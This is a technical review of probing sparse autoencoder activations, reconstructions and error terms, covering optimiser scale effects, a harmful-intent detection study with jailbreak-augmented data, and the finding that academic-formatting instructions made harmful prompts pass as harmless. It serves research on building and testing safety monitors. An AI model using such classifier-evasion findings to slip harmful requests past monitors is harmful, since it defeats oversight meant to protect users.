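Hua noticed that probes trained with AdamW seemed sensitive to the norm, or length, of their input vectors. The error term had about half the norm of the activation or the reconstruction. Doubling every vector can change what a probe learns, even though it adds no information.

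The effect on an L2 penalty is exact. Logistic regression with this penalty minimises:

average prediction loss + λ‖w‖²

If every vector v is halved to v/2, the weights must double from w to 2w to produce the same scores, which raises the penalty from λ‖w‖² to 4λ‖w‖². Training on the halved vectors with strength λ is therefore the same as training on the original vectors with strength 4λ.

A heavier penalty can raise or lower test performance. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the input is (y + n, n), where n is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives y exactly, so the ideal weights have the ratio 1 to −1. Ridge regression, a linear method with squared-error loss, has an exact solution here. With λ = 2, the weights are about (0.23, −0.15). If the input is halved and λ stays the same, they are about (0.17, −0.06). The second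 probe gives the second coordinate less weight relative to the first, so its scores contain more noise relative to the signal.

That is a disadvantage if the second coordinate really tracks the noise. But in a small training set with many coordinates, one may match the noise by chance. Suppose that on test data the second coordinate is unrelated noise of the same size. The table gives the test AUC of the same two probes in each situation.

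| Second coordinate on test data | Full-size input | Halved input |
|---|---|---|
| Still matches the noise | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Halving the input lowers the AUC in the first row and raises it in the second. The error term's smaller norm alone therefore does not predict whether its probe's AUC will rise or fall. In both rows, lowering λ from 2 to 0.5 for the halved input would give exactly the same scores as the full-size input, so the penalty needs tuning separately for each part.

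The same arithmetic applies to Hua's second result. If Hua used one fixed penalty on unscaled vectors, the error-term probe was penalized about four times as much as the activation probe for producing the same scores. The residual stream's lead could then be too large if the heavier penalty removed useful patterns, or too small if it removed accidental ones.

### What AdamW does with a smaller input

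AdamW is sensitive to scale for a different reason. It divides each weight's recent average gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the gradients are. Halving the input halves the gradients, but the weights still change as fast as before, so the scores grow half as fast. With plain gradient descent, which has no such division, they would grow a quarter as fast.

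AdamW's weight decay does little to control this. The optimiser shrinks the weights slightly at every step, separately from the gradient update. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, notes that this shrinkage is not equivalent to an L2 penalty under an adaptive optimiser such as AdamW. The study searched over optimisers, learning rates, schedules and decay strengths, and none of the probes it selected used weight decay.

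Current probing studies still use AdamW. The general recipe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.003 and 1,000 training steps. In that many steps, a weight that starts at zero can grow to roughly 0.1. The decay shrinks a weight by only about 0.03% over the whole run, so the length of training limits the weights far more. This recipe can be reasonable for comparing probes on activations from a single layer, as the Gemini study does. But with x, x̂ and ε as inputs, the same 1,000 steps could leave the three probes at different stages of training.

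Hua did not have time to look for the cause of the reversal, but at least two explanations fit. The probe on ε may in effect have stopped training earlier because its scores grew more slowly, so it fit fewer accidental patterns in the training data. Gemma-2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so a linear probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly when a dataset has fewer training examples than that. Alternatively, a few very large coordinates in x may have slowed AdamW down, and the SAE may have reconstructed them well enough that they were nearly absent from ε.

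A simple test could show whether the error-term probe is more accurate than the probe on x because of the overall scale of x or because of its large coordinates. The test trains an AdamW probe on x/2, which contains the same information as x and has about the same norm as the error term. If its accuracy rises to that of the error-term probe, scale explains the gap. If it does not, but rescaling each coordinate of x separately closes the gap, large coordinates are the more likely cause.

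### A procedure for comparing the three parts

Some steps below follow published practice. Advice marked "inference" rests on the arithmetic above or on general reasoning, and no cited study tests it.

1. **Use the same examples for all three inputs.** Save each activation once, compute the reconstruction from it, and subtract to get the error term. The software package *sae probes* can store activations for reuse and run the 113 tasks on activations or SAE latents, so a researcher would only have to add probes on x̂ and ε. Some SAE code rescales activations before encoding them. If the researcher forgets to undo this, ε contains a scaled copy of x and the probe on it will do well for that reason alone. The symptom is an explained variance far below the published figure for the SAE (inference).

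2. **Keep related examples on the same side of the split.** *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses cross-validation that takes account of paired examples. In data like Hua's, a statement and its negation should stay together. Otherwise, a probe can memorise a city and country from a true statement in training and then wrongly call the negated version true in testing. The symptom is a score that changes sharply when the researcher groups the examples (inference).

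3. **Fix the layer and token position in advance.** Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results inflates the score. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes twelve layers of each model, the inflation averages between 0.001 and 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task. That is enough to create a "slight" advantage. The paper's remedy is to choose the layer for each test fold by accuracy on the other folds. For a three-way comparison, x, x̂ and ε should all come from the same layer, because separate choices would favour the part with the noisiest scores (inference). The symptom is a best layer that changes from split to split.

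4. **Fit the scaling on training data only.** One option is to divide each part by a single number, such as its average norm. The other is to standardise, which gives every coordinate a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as *Character Information in Language Models* and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* do. Standardising also enlarges coordinates that the SAE reconstructed almost perfectly, so it can change which patterns in ε a penalised probe finds. It is worth checking that the order of the three parts is the same under both options (inference). If the means and variances include test examples, information leaks into training, and the symptom is a score that falls once the scaling uses training data alone.

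5. **Tune the penalty separately for each part.** Try a wide range, for example powers of ten from 0.0001 to 10,000, and choose on validation data that is not part of the test set. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does something similar for vision models. It searches over learning rates and weight decays for each condition when comparing probes on raw activations with probes on SAE codes. *Telling FIBS* instead tunes on one language model and reuses the settings for others. That saves computation, but in a comparison of x, x̂ and ε it would bring back the scale problem (inference). A best value at the edge of the range is a sign that the range is too narrow. Penalties from different papers are hard to compare, because some software sums the loss over examples and some averages it. With 1,000 examples, a penalty of 10 on the summed loss equals 0.01 on the average.

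6. **Check that the fit has converged and does not depend on scale.** With a positive L2 penalty, logistic regression has a single best set of weights, so any optimiser that runs long enough should reach the same answer. If AdamW and a standard solver disagree on the same penalised loss, at least one has stopped too early. Repeat the whole procedure on x/2, including the penalty sweep. If its AUC differs noticeably from the AUC on x, the procedure still depends on scale and cannot support a claim about ε (inference).

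7. **Repeat with several seeds, and vary the right thing.** *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) uses three seeds for some of its nonlinear probes and notes that its linear probes are deterministic given the training data. For deterministic probes, a new seed is only informative if it changes the split into training and test examples. The seed used to train the SAE matters as well. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, using probes on a few latents over 113 tasks. The AUC varied by 0.0056 on a Gemma model and 0.0040 on a Qwen model. Probes on the whole reconstruction or error term may vary by a different amount, but these figures are a reason to distrust gaps of a few thousandths from a single SAE (inference). The symptom is a gap that changes sign between seeds.

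8. **Compare the parts within each dataset.** Some concepts are much harder to probe than others, and this variation can hide a small but consistent gap. The remedy is to take the difference on each dataset before averaging (inference):

d = AUC on ε − AUC on x

standard error of the mean difference = (standard deviation of d) / √(number of datasets)

Suppose there are 113 datasets, the AUCs on each part have a standard deviation of 0.12 across datasets, and the differences between two parts on the same dataset have a standard deviation of only 0.02. The standard error of the average difference is then about 0.002, but it would be about 0.016 if a researcher treated the two sets of AUCs as unrelated samples. An average gap of 0.006 would be about three standard errors in the paired analysis and less than half of one in the unpaired analysis.

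Scores should first be averaged across seeds within each dataset, because five seeds on 113 datasets do not give 565 independent results. Datasets built from the same source texts are not fully independent either, so the uncertainty may be larger than the formula gives.

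## Testing what the reconstruction loses

To measure what an SAE loses, a researcher can train one probe on the activation x and another on the reconstruction x̂, using the same texts and labels, and compare their scores:

gap = AUC on x − AUC on x̂

A positive gap means the concept is harder to read linearly from the reconstruction. The size of the gap can depend heavily on the test data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the gap was about 27 times larger on texts of a different kind from the training data than on held-out texts similar to it.

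### The harmful-intent study

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. The label describes the request rather than the model's response, so a harmful prompt stays harmful even if a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's refusals) succeeds. They used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of one of Google's open-weight models, and took activations from layer 20, where probing was most reliable. Taking the maximum over all tokens worked best, but using only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well.

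For training, they took harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from the Alpaca instruction dataset. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts. They also put harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting alarming words. The shifted test set used datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples (the ordinary test set) and 3,850 shifted examples.

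The probe on x had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and ordinary test sets and 0.999 under shift. The table shows how much lower the AUC was for the probe on x̂.

| SAE | Training | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Under shift, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction therefore had an AUC of about 0.951. It ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, compared with at most 0.1% for the probe on x.

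The gap on the ordinary test set is too small to mean much. If half of the 1,014 prompts are harmful, a single harmful prompt scored below every harmless one would lower the AUC by 1/507, or about 0.002, and one mislabelled example could cause that. If half of the shifted prompts are harmful too, about 92 of them would have to score below every harmless one to produce a gap of 0.048.

Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs because they suspected that the original training data was unsuitable. Google DeepMind had trained the SAEs on the chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining data formatted as user prompts, without conversations generated by the model. Fine-tuning on conversations reduced the shifted gap by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well. Adding the harmful-intent prompts themselves to the fine-tuning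 data made no significant difference, which is some evidence that unfamiliar prompts were not the main problem. But the fine-tuning was short and SAE training is noisy, so both this result and the reduction in the gap may be unreliable.

The study also tested k-sparse probes, which use only k selected latents. Under distribution shift, these did distinctly worse than the probe on x, which stayed nearly perfect. Smith and colleagues had expected k-sparse probes to generalise better, because a few meaningful latents leave less room for accidental patterns. Probes on a single latent generally failed to fit even the training set, although the best latent in a fine-tuned SAE sometimes came close to the probe on x. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap with the probe on x, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data and do well on the ordinary test set. Choosing latents by the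 difference in their mean strength between the two classes gave similar results to choosing them by L1-penalised regression.

SAEs did help clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final experiments. Otherwise, the probe on x would probably have learned some of these differences and done worse under shift.

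### Why an ordinary test set hides the loss

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn:

- Noise predicts the label only in the training examples.
- A spurious correlation also predicts it in new examples from the same sources, but not in other data.
- True signal predicts it everywhere.

With enough training data, a probe learns to ignore noise. But using spurious correlations raises its score on an ordinary test set as much as using true signal does. If an SAE drops part of the true signal, the probe on the reconstruction x̂ can rely more on spurious correlations, with little change in its ordinary test score.

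A toy example shows how large the effect can be. The activation has ten coordinates, and in training each is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Nine coordinates carry true signal, while the tenth is spurious and its sign becomes random under distribution shift. All ten are equally useful in training, so the best linear probe weights them equally. The table compares the activation with reconstructions from two SAEs that keep the spurious coordinate but set most of the others to zero.

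| Probe input | AUC on ordinary test | AUC under shift |
|---|---|---|
| All ten coordinates | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| Two true coordinates and the spurious one | above 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| One true coordinate and the spurious one | above 0.9999 | 0.86 |

The ordinary test set shows no loss in either case. The loss appears on the shifted set, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much signal the SAE dropped. Losing seven of the nine true coordinates widens the gap by only about 0.01, and losing an eighth adds another 0.12.

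The SAE may also reconstruct the shifted texts less accurately. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike the training data activate more latents and often have a larger reconstruction error. If so, even a probe that relied only on true signal could do worse on x̂ under shift.

One way to separate the two effects is to train another probe on the reconstructions of some of the shifted prompts and test it on the rest. If its AUC is close to 1, the reconstruction still contains a usable direction, and the original probe learned a different one because of its training data. If its AUC stays near 0.95, the SAE has probably made the concept harder to read on those prompts. The new probe could learn spurious correlations within the shifted set, however, so the training and test prompts should come from different jailbreaks and sources.

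### What could explain the gap

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the SAEs did worse, and suspect that more than one applies:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, so even a perfect SAE would not isolate it in a few latents.
- It may be a vague concept that depends on the labellers' values, although it would then be surprising that a linear probe generalises so well.
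- The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly.
- The dictionary may lack some directions that belong to the true signal.
- The latents may represent spurious patterns as well as they represent the true signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

These suggestions mainly address the k-sparse probes. Fewer of them can explain the gap between probes on x̂ and x, because a probe on x̂ can combine as many directions as it needs. If the SAE were perfect, x̂ would equal x and the two probes would be the same, however complicated or vague the concept. Missing directions or latents with the wrong strength can produce a gap, and spurious patterns can then widen it, as in the toy case.

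The same distinction matters for an objection from Sam Marks, whose XOR experiment inspired Hua's. Marks argued that sparse probing tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, a hypothesis that could be false even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, replied that a large gap still counts against SAEs, whether it arises because harmful intent isn't a true concept or because the SAEs failed to learn it. Marks's point weakens the k-sparse results as evidence about SAEs, but it does not affect the reconstruction result, since a perfect SAE would have no gap there.

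Smith and colleagues did not probe the error term ε, so the claim that it holds the lost information is an inference. Since x̂ and ε add up to x, ε must contribute something that the probe on x̂ lacked. But a probe might not be able to read harmful intent from ε alone, because ε might only correct mistakes in x̂ and be uninformative without it. The reconstruction x̂ may also contain a good direction that its probe did not find. A probe on ε, trained and tested on the same prompts as the probe on x̂, would provide more direct evidence.

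### Other comparisons

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, also probed reconstructions directly. They trained TopK SAEs on text that the language model generated from an empty prompt, and compared them with SAEs trained on web text. They fitted logistic regression probes to the activations, latents and reconstructions, using four standard datasets: two for sentiment, one for news topics and one for grammatical acceptability. The SAEs trained on the model's own text did better overall in this probing test. How much concept information is lost in reconstruction therefore seems to depend on the SAE's training data as well as its size and sparsity.

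Their test may understate the loss at individual tokens because they averaged each representation over the whole text. If the SAE overestimates a direction on one token and underestimates it on another, the two errors partly cancel in the average, but not for a monitor that reads a single token. The test also didn't include shifted data, where the gap appeared in the harmful-intent study.

Most other comparisons use the latents f instead of the reconstruction. The two tests are related, because x̂ = Df + c. For any probe weights w on the reconstruction:

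w · x̂ = (Dᵀw) · f + w · c

Every linear score on x̂ is therefore also a linear score on the latents, apart from a constant. The reverse is not true, because there are more latents than dimensions in x̂, so different combinations of latents can give the same reconstruction. A probe on all the latents can succeed where a probe on x̂ fails, but with limited data it can also do worse, since it has many more weights to fit.

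*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, from layer 8 onward, probes for laughter, emotion and accent did about as well on the SAE's 16,384 latents as on the 896-dimensional activations. This suggests that the latents kept the information, but the decoder could still have made it harder to recover from the reconstruction. The activation probes already scored above 0.99 AUC by layer 8, so the comparison has the same ceiling problem as the ordinary test set for harmful intent.

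Probes on latents can beat probes on activations even when the SAE has lost information. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found this in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* when they took each latent's maximum over the tokens of a text. They note that the TopK rule destroys some information.

### Why explained variance cannot replace the probe test

Probing a reconstruction requires labels, while explained variance can be computed from activations alone and is usually available for a released SAE. The small-direction case showed that explained variance can be high even when the reconstruction loses a concept. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how much error can remain in real models when explained variance is high.

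Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early layers write them into the residual stream, and later attention layers use the affected tokens as a default place to direct attention. Because these values are so large, most of the variance can lie along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance. They call the rest "content variance".

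The error term can be split into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. Dividing by the total variance gives:

U = w₁U₁ + (1 − w₁)U꜀

Here U is the unexplained share of the total variance, or 1 minus the explained variance. U₁ is the unexplained share along PC1, U꜀ is the unexplained share of the content variance, and w₁ is the share of the total variance along PC1. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero and U is approximately (1 − w₁)U꜀.

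For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ was 99.888% and the SAEs left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. The formula gives the unexplained fraction of total variance as 0.00112 × 0.330, or about 0.00037. The SAEs therefore explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside one direction. The unexplained fraction of total variance understated the content error by a factor of about 890.

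Delisle and Tan also trained probes on the activations themselves, with and without PC1. They used four datasets covering sentiment, news topics and emotions, and averaged the activations over up to 64 tokens. The table combines these results with the SAE figures for four of their models.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Explained variance | Content variance unexplained | Probe accuracy on x | Without PC1 | PC1 alone |
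|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 86.4% | 86.6% | 39.8% |

An SAE for Qwen that returned the first principal component (PC1) exactly, and the mean for every other component, would explain about 99.9% of the variance. But a probe on its reconstruction would be only 38.7% accurate, compared with 86.2% on the activation. Random guessing would average about 35% on these datasets, so PC1 contains almost no information about the labels, and removing it does not hurt the probes.

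Ranking SAEs by explained variance can also be misleading. Qwen's SAEs have the highest explained variance in the table but miss the largest share of the content. A single SAE's score can also change with the length of the test texts. A publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance on texts of 128 tokens and 88.1% on texts of 2,049 tokens, while the explained share of the content variance rose slightly, from 80.6% to 82.2%. PC1 had a much smaller share of the variance in the longer texts, so reconstructing it well contributed less to the overall score.

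The problem is milder in many released SAEs. The content error was typically only 2–5% larger than the total error in the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, and about twice as large in Gemma Scope 2. But the gap was larger for four Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, close to the layer used for the harmful-intent study. They left 15–25% of all the variance and 23–39% of the content variance unexplained. That is easily enough for a concept to be lost, but these figures don't show whether harmful intent was.

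Leaving PC1 out of the calculation measures reconstruction better, but it still doesn't measure how well the reconstruction preserves concepts. Delisle and Tan trained other SAEs on activations without PC1 and added it back afterwards. For Qwen, this cut the unexplained content variance from 33.0% to 21.8%, and the harm to the model's predictions from using reconstructed activations fell by 44%. But probes on 20 latents gained only 0.4 percentage points in accuracy (95% interval −0.1 to 0.9). Those probes used a small part of each dictionary, so a probe on the whole reconstruction might have improved more.

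*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tuned an SAE for Pythia-160M to improve its reconstructions. Across the eight tasks tested, probes on all the latents performed no worse after the change, but the paper does not claim the SAE became more interpretable. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-task study, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks.

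Probes can also perform just as well after part of an activation is removed. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) removes "quiet" directions from activations before training an SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, probes did about as well without these directions as with them at layer 12, and slightly better at layer 20. But without them, and with no SAE involved, the model recovered only 92–95% of its performance on a standard measure of next-token prediction. An error term can therefore contain information the model uses even when probes for the tested concepts perform as well on the reconstruction as on the original activation.

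## Testing whether individual latents expose the concept

A probe on the reconstruction x̂ can combine the contributions of thousands of latents. If it succeeds, the reconstruction has preserved the concept, but someone reading through the dictionary would find it only if one latent or a small group of latents responded to the concept and to little else. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* therefore also trains probes on the single best latent, to test whether one dictionary direction carries laughter or an accent by itself.

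Even when the SAE loses nothing, a probe on the reconstruction x̂ can separate a concept perfectly while the best single latent barely beats chance. Suppose the concept is "the text mentions a mammal" and the dictionary has 20 relevant latents, one for dogs, one for whales and so on. Each fires on a different 5% of the positive texts and never on a negative one. If their decoder directions share a common "mammal" component, a probe on x̂ can have an AUC of 1. The best single latent separates only the 5% of positives on which it fires, and the other 95% tie with the negatives, so its AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. Combining five latents raises the AUC to 0.625, and combining ten raises it to 0.75.

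### How k-sparse probing works

To pick the k latents for a k-sparse probe, Kantamneni and colleagues use the difference in class means. For each latent i, they calculate:

scoreᵢ = |mean of fᵢ over positive training texts − mean of fᵢ over negative training texts|

The test fits a logistic regression to the k highest-scoring latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

This rule tends to select latents with large values. Suppose one latent averages 20 on positive texts and 18 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 1.5 and 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The rule ranks the first latent higher because its means differ by 2 rather than 0.8. But if the values are normally distributed, the first latent's AUC is 0.61 and the second's is above 0.99. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) acknowledge this weakness in *Activation Probes Are Reliable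 With a Handful of Positive Examples*, citing a finding from the 113-task study that a normalised rule does better when k is below 32, while the simple rule is good enough for larger k. The choice of rule therefore matters most for claims about one or a few latents.

Selecting latents is part of training, so letting test examples influence it will inflate the score. With 100,000 latents to choose from, some will match the test labels by chance. Delisle and Tan repeat the selection inside each cross-validation fold. They rank latents by the mutual information between the label and whether the latent fires, a measure that does not depend on the latent's scale. They also report the accuracy of 20 randomly chosen active latents, which shows how much the selection contributes.

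### The 113-task comparison

Kantamneni and colleagues (ICML 2025) tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had good probing methods. They used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma, they probed layer 20, where probes on the activations did best.

Their pool of ordinary methods consisted of logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, each with ten settings to choose from. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They then added k-sparse probes to the pool and repeated the procedure, using the change in test AUC to measure what the SAE adds.

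With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. The SAE probes' lead on validation data did not carry over to test data. Adding several SAE probes to the pool raises the chance that one scores highest on validation data by luck, which could explain part of the fall. But the best SAE probe also performed worse than the best ordinary method in Kantamneni and colleagues' direct comparison.

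They also varied the SAE and the number of latents:

- **Width** made almost no difference. On average, smaller dictionaries did very slightly better.
- **L0** mattered more. SAEs with more active latents per token gave better probes.
- **k** mattered too. On almost every task, AUC rose as k went from 1 to 512, usually smoothly.

The effect of k is most relevant to whether latents isolate concepts. If one latent fully captured a concept, the curve would be flat from k = 1. A smooth rise suggests that the useful information is spread over many latents, as in the mammal example. The main experiments used dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, each with the highest available L0, and set k to 16 or 128. These choices were made after the test scores on the ordinary tasks were known, which if anything favours the SAEs.

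SAE probes seemed more likely to help when training data are poor, so the study tested four such situations.

| Situation | What changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Pool with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Pool with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression on x against one SAE probe |
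| Distribution shift | Translated or altered test texts, on 8 tasks | Logistic regression on x against one SAE probe |

SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of them. The procedure chose an SAE probe on as many as 40 tasks, but this is misleading because many methods had perfect validation scores when there were very few examples, and the tie-breaking rule favored SAEs. On Llama, SAE probes also failed to help with scarce data, class imbalance or label noise. Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat the distribution shift test on Llama.

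Tyagi and Heimersheim tested a more extreme shortage, with 1 to 10 positive examples and many negative ones. They compared 13 types of probe on spam emails and on a benchmark of dishonest answers. Compared with balanced training, adding the extra negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty across the five best probe types, so these gains do not measure the benefit of SAEs. Consistent with the earlier study, an SAE dictionary of 262,000 latents with an L0 of 259 did worse than one of 16,000 with an L0 of 408. The SAE probes used 1,024 latents, far too many to show that a concept is isolated.

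A k-sparse probe can be slightly worse than a probe on x and still very good, so losing that comparison does not mean that the latents fail to expose the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's "true" features might give only a mild advantage. Using one layer for every task may also put k-sparse probes at a disadvantage. If the model represents a concept cleanly at layer 25, a probe on x at layer 20 can combine many weak traces of it, but a probe on a few latents cannot.

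### What the best latents respond to

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues also found the best single latent in a dictionary of 131,000 and had GPT-4o describe what activates it. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Automatic description of the best latent | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms | 0.999 |
| Athlete plays basketball | Basketball teams, players and terms | 0.943 |
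| Historical figure is male | References to women | 0.892 |
| Place is in Italy | Names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 |
| ChatGPT wrote the text | Statistical or numerical data | 0.816 |
| News article's topic (three tasks) | Mathematical or programming notation | 0.988–0.991 |

Some latents expose a concept on their own, at least on ordinary test data. (The latent for women works for the male task because the probe can give it a negative weight.) But the lower rows show that a high AUC doesn't prove that a latent exposes the concept. The description of the Italy latent is probably wrong, since its AUC implies that it responds to Italian things. The latent for ChatGPT's writing fires mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often end in a full stop and human texts in a space. One latent was best for all three news topics, and Kantamneni and colleagues classify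 it as a detector of text length. Its AUC of 0.99 alone might suggest that the SAE had isolated news topics.

The "living room" latent has a fitting description and an AUC above 0.99 on the original test sentences, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated those sentences into French. When they translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. It detects the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, and the original test set could not distinguish the two.

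Descriptions did not reliably identify the latents that would transfer, either. Kantamneni and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight candidate latents by relevance to this task. It ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but it was the one with the highest AUC on French text, at 0.648. Dropping the latents that o1 considered irrelevant raised AUC under shift by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, and did not help on a third. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of those losses.

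A single latent can also be more accurate than the labels suggest. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent had an AUC of only 0.76. Some of its apparent errors were sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which the dataset labels grammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was much more accurate than logistic regression on x. This is probably because a probe with a single input has little capacity to learn the dataset's mistakes. However, researchers also found mislabelled sentences by inspecting the most confident errors of logistic regression on x, which also relied on punctuation in the ChatGPT task. The latents made these problems easier to notice, but researchers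 could have found them without an SAE.

### Results that favour latents, and the dispute over pooling

Earlier work had been more encouraging about latents. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary experiments at Anthropic on detecting prompts about biological weapons, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained probes on latents and on activations, using synthetic prompts. On synthetic test data, probes on max-pooled latents (each latent's maximum over all tokens) did as well as or slightly better than probes on activations. On prompts written by people, probes on activations did slightly better. Latents had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for activations.

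The latents also exposed a flaw in the training data. One latent that responded to instructions about academic formatting counted strongly towards "harmless". The team added each of three such instructions separately to 300 harmful prompts, and both kinds of classifier classified almost all of the resulting 900 prompts as harmless. Phrases chosen from the coordinates of the activation were far less effective. The latent therefore helped explain the errors of a probe that did not use the SAE.

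In an early result on the error term from the same work, adding an error-term probe's prediction to the latents closed the gap where latents alone had done worse than activations. More surprisingly, a probe on the error term alone did about as well as probes on the latents or the activations. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further, but suggested that shrinkage from the L1 penalty was the cause, which would mean x̂ and ε carry redundant information.

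Kantamneni and colleagues argue that the comparison used a weak baseline. When Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the activations, they took the maximum of each coordinate separately. That makes sense for latents, which may each have a meaning, but not for coordinates, which probably have none. A better baseline learns which tokens to attend to:

score = Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), summed over tokens t

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and v is a learned direction used to score each token. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are largest for tokens whose activations align with another learned direction, q.

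They tested this on a random sample of 60 of their datasets, using 128 latents. SAE probes on the last token beat activation probes on the same token 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the latents across tokens, while leaving the baseline at the last token, raised this to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when both kinds of probe could use either the last token or pooling, with the attention-style probe available for activations. Most of the apparent benefit of latents therefore came from letting only the SAE probes use the whole text. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, which suggests that not all 60 datasets entered the final count. With so few wins, the exact rates are uncertain.

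Gallifant and co-authors also reported an advantage for latents in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025). They summed each latent's activity over the text, then binarized it to 1 if the latent was active and 0 if not. Probes on all the binarized latents beat probes on the model's hidden states and a baseline that counts words. Latents from middle layers often did best. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the hidden-state probes used only a single token, so the comparison has the same imbalance. When they binarized max-pooled latents in their own experiment, the results got worse. Because Gallifant and co-authors used all the latents, their result shows that the SAE's code is useful as a whole, but not that a few latents isolate each concept.

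The strongest practical result in favour of latents is in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in interpretability. Goodfire describes a system for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the team trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones. Probes on latents from Llama 3.1 8B found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on activations, including attention probes, and Rakuten adopted the latent probes. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the latent probes at finding exact boundaries, and better when partial matches counted.

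Goodfire offers several reasons why its results differ from those of Kantamneni and colleagues. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger, the SAE had only 32,768 latents, and the probes labelled individual tokens instead of whole texts. Much of the data was in Japanese, and on English data alone the latents had no advantage. The best SAE probe was a random forest and the best activation probe used boosted trees, so the classifiers differed as well as the inputs. Goodfire also reports a random forest on activations, but neither method is linear or limited to a few latents. The result is good evidence that latents can be useful inputs under this kind of shift, but weak evidence about where a linear probe would find the concept. Outsiders cannot check the result on Rakuten's messages, which are private.

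### Answerability and deception

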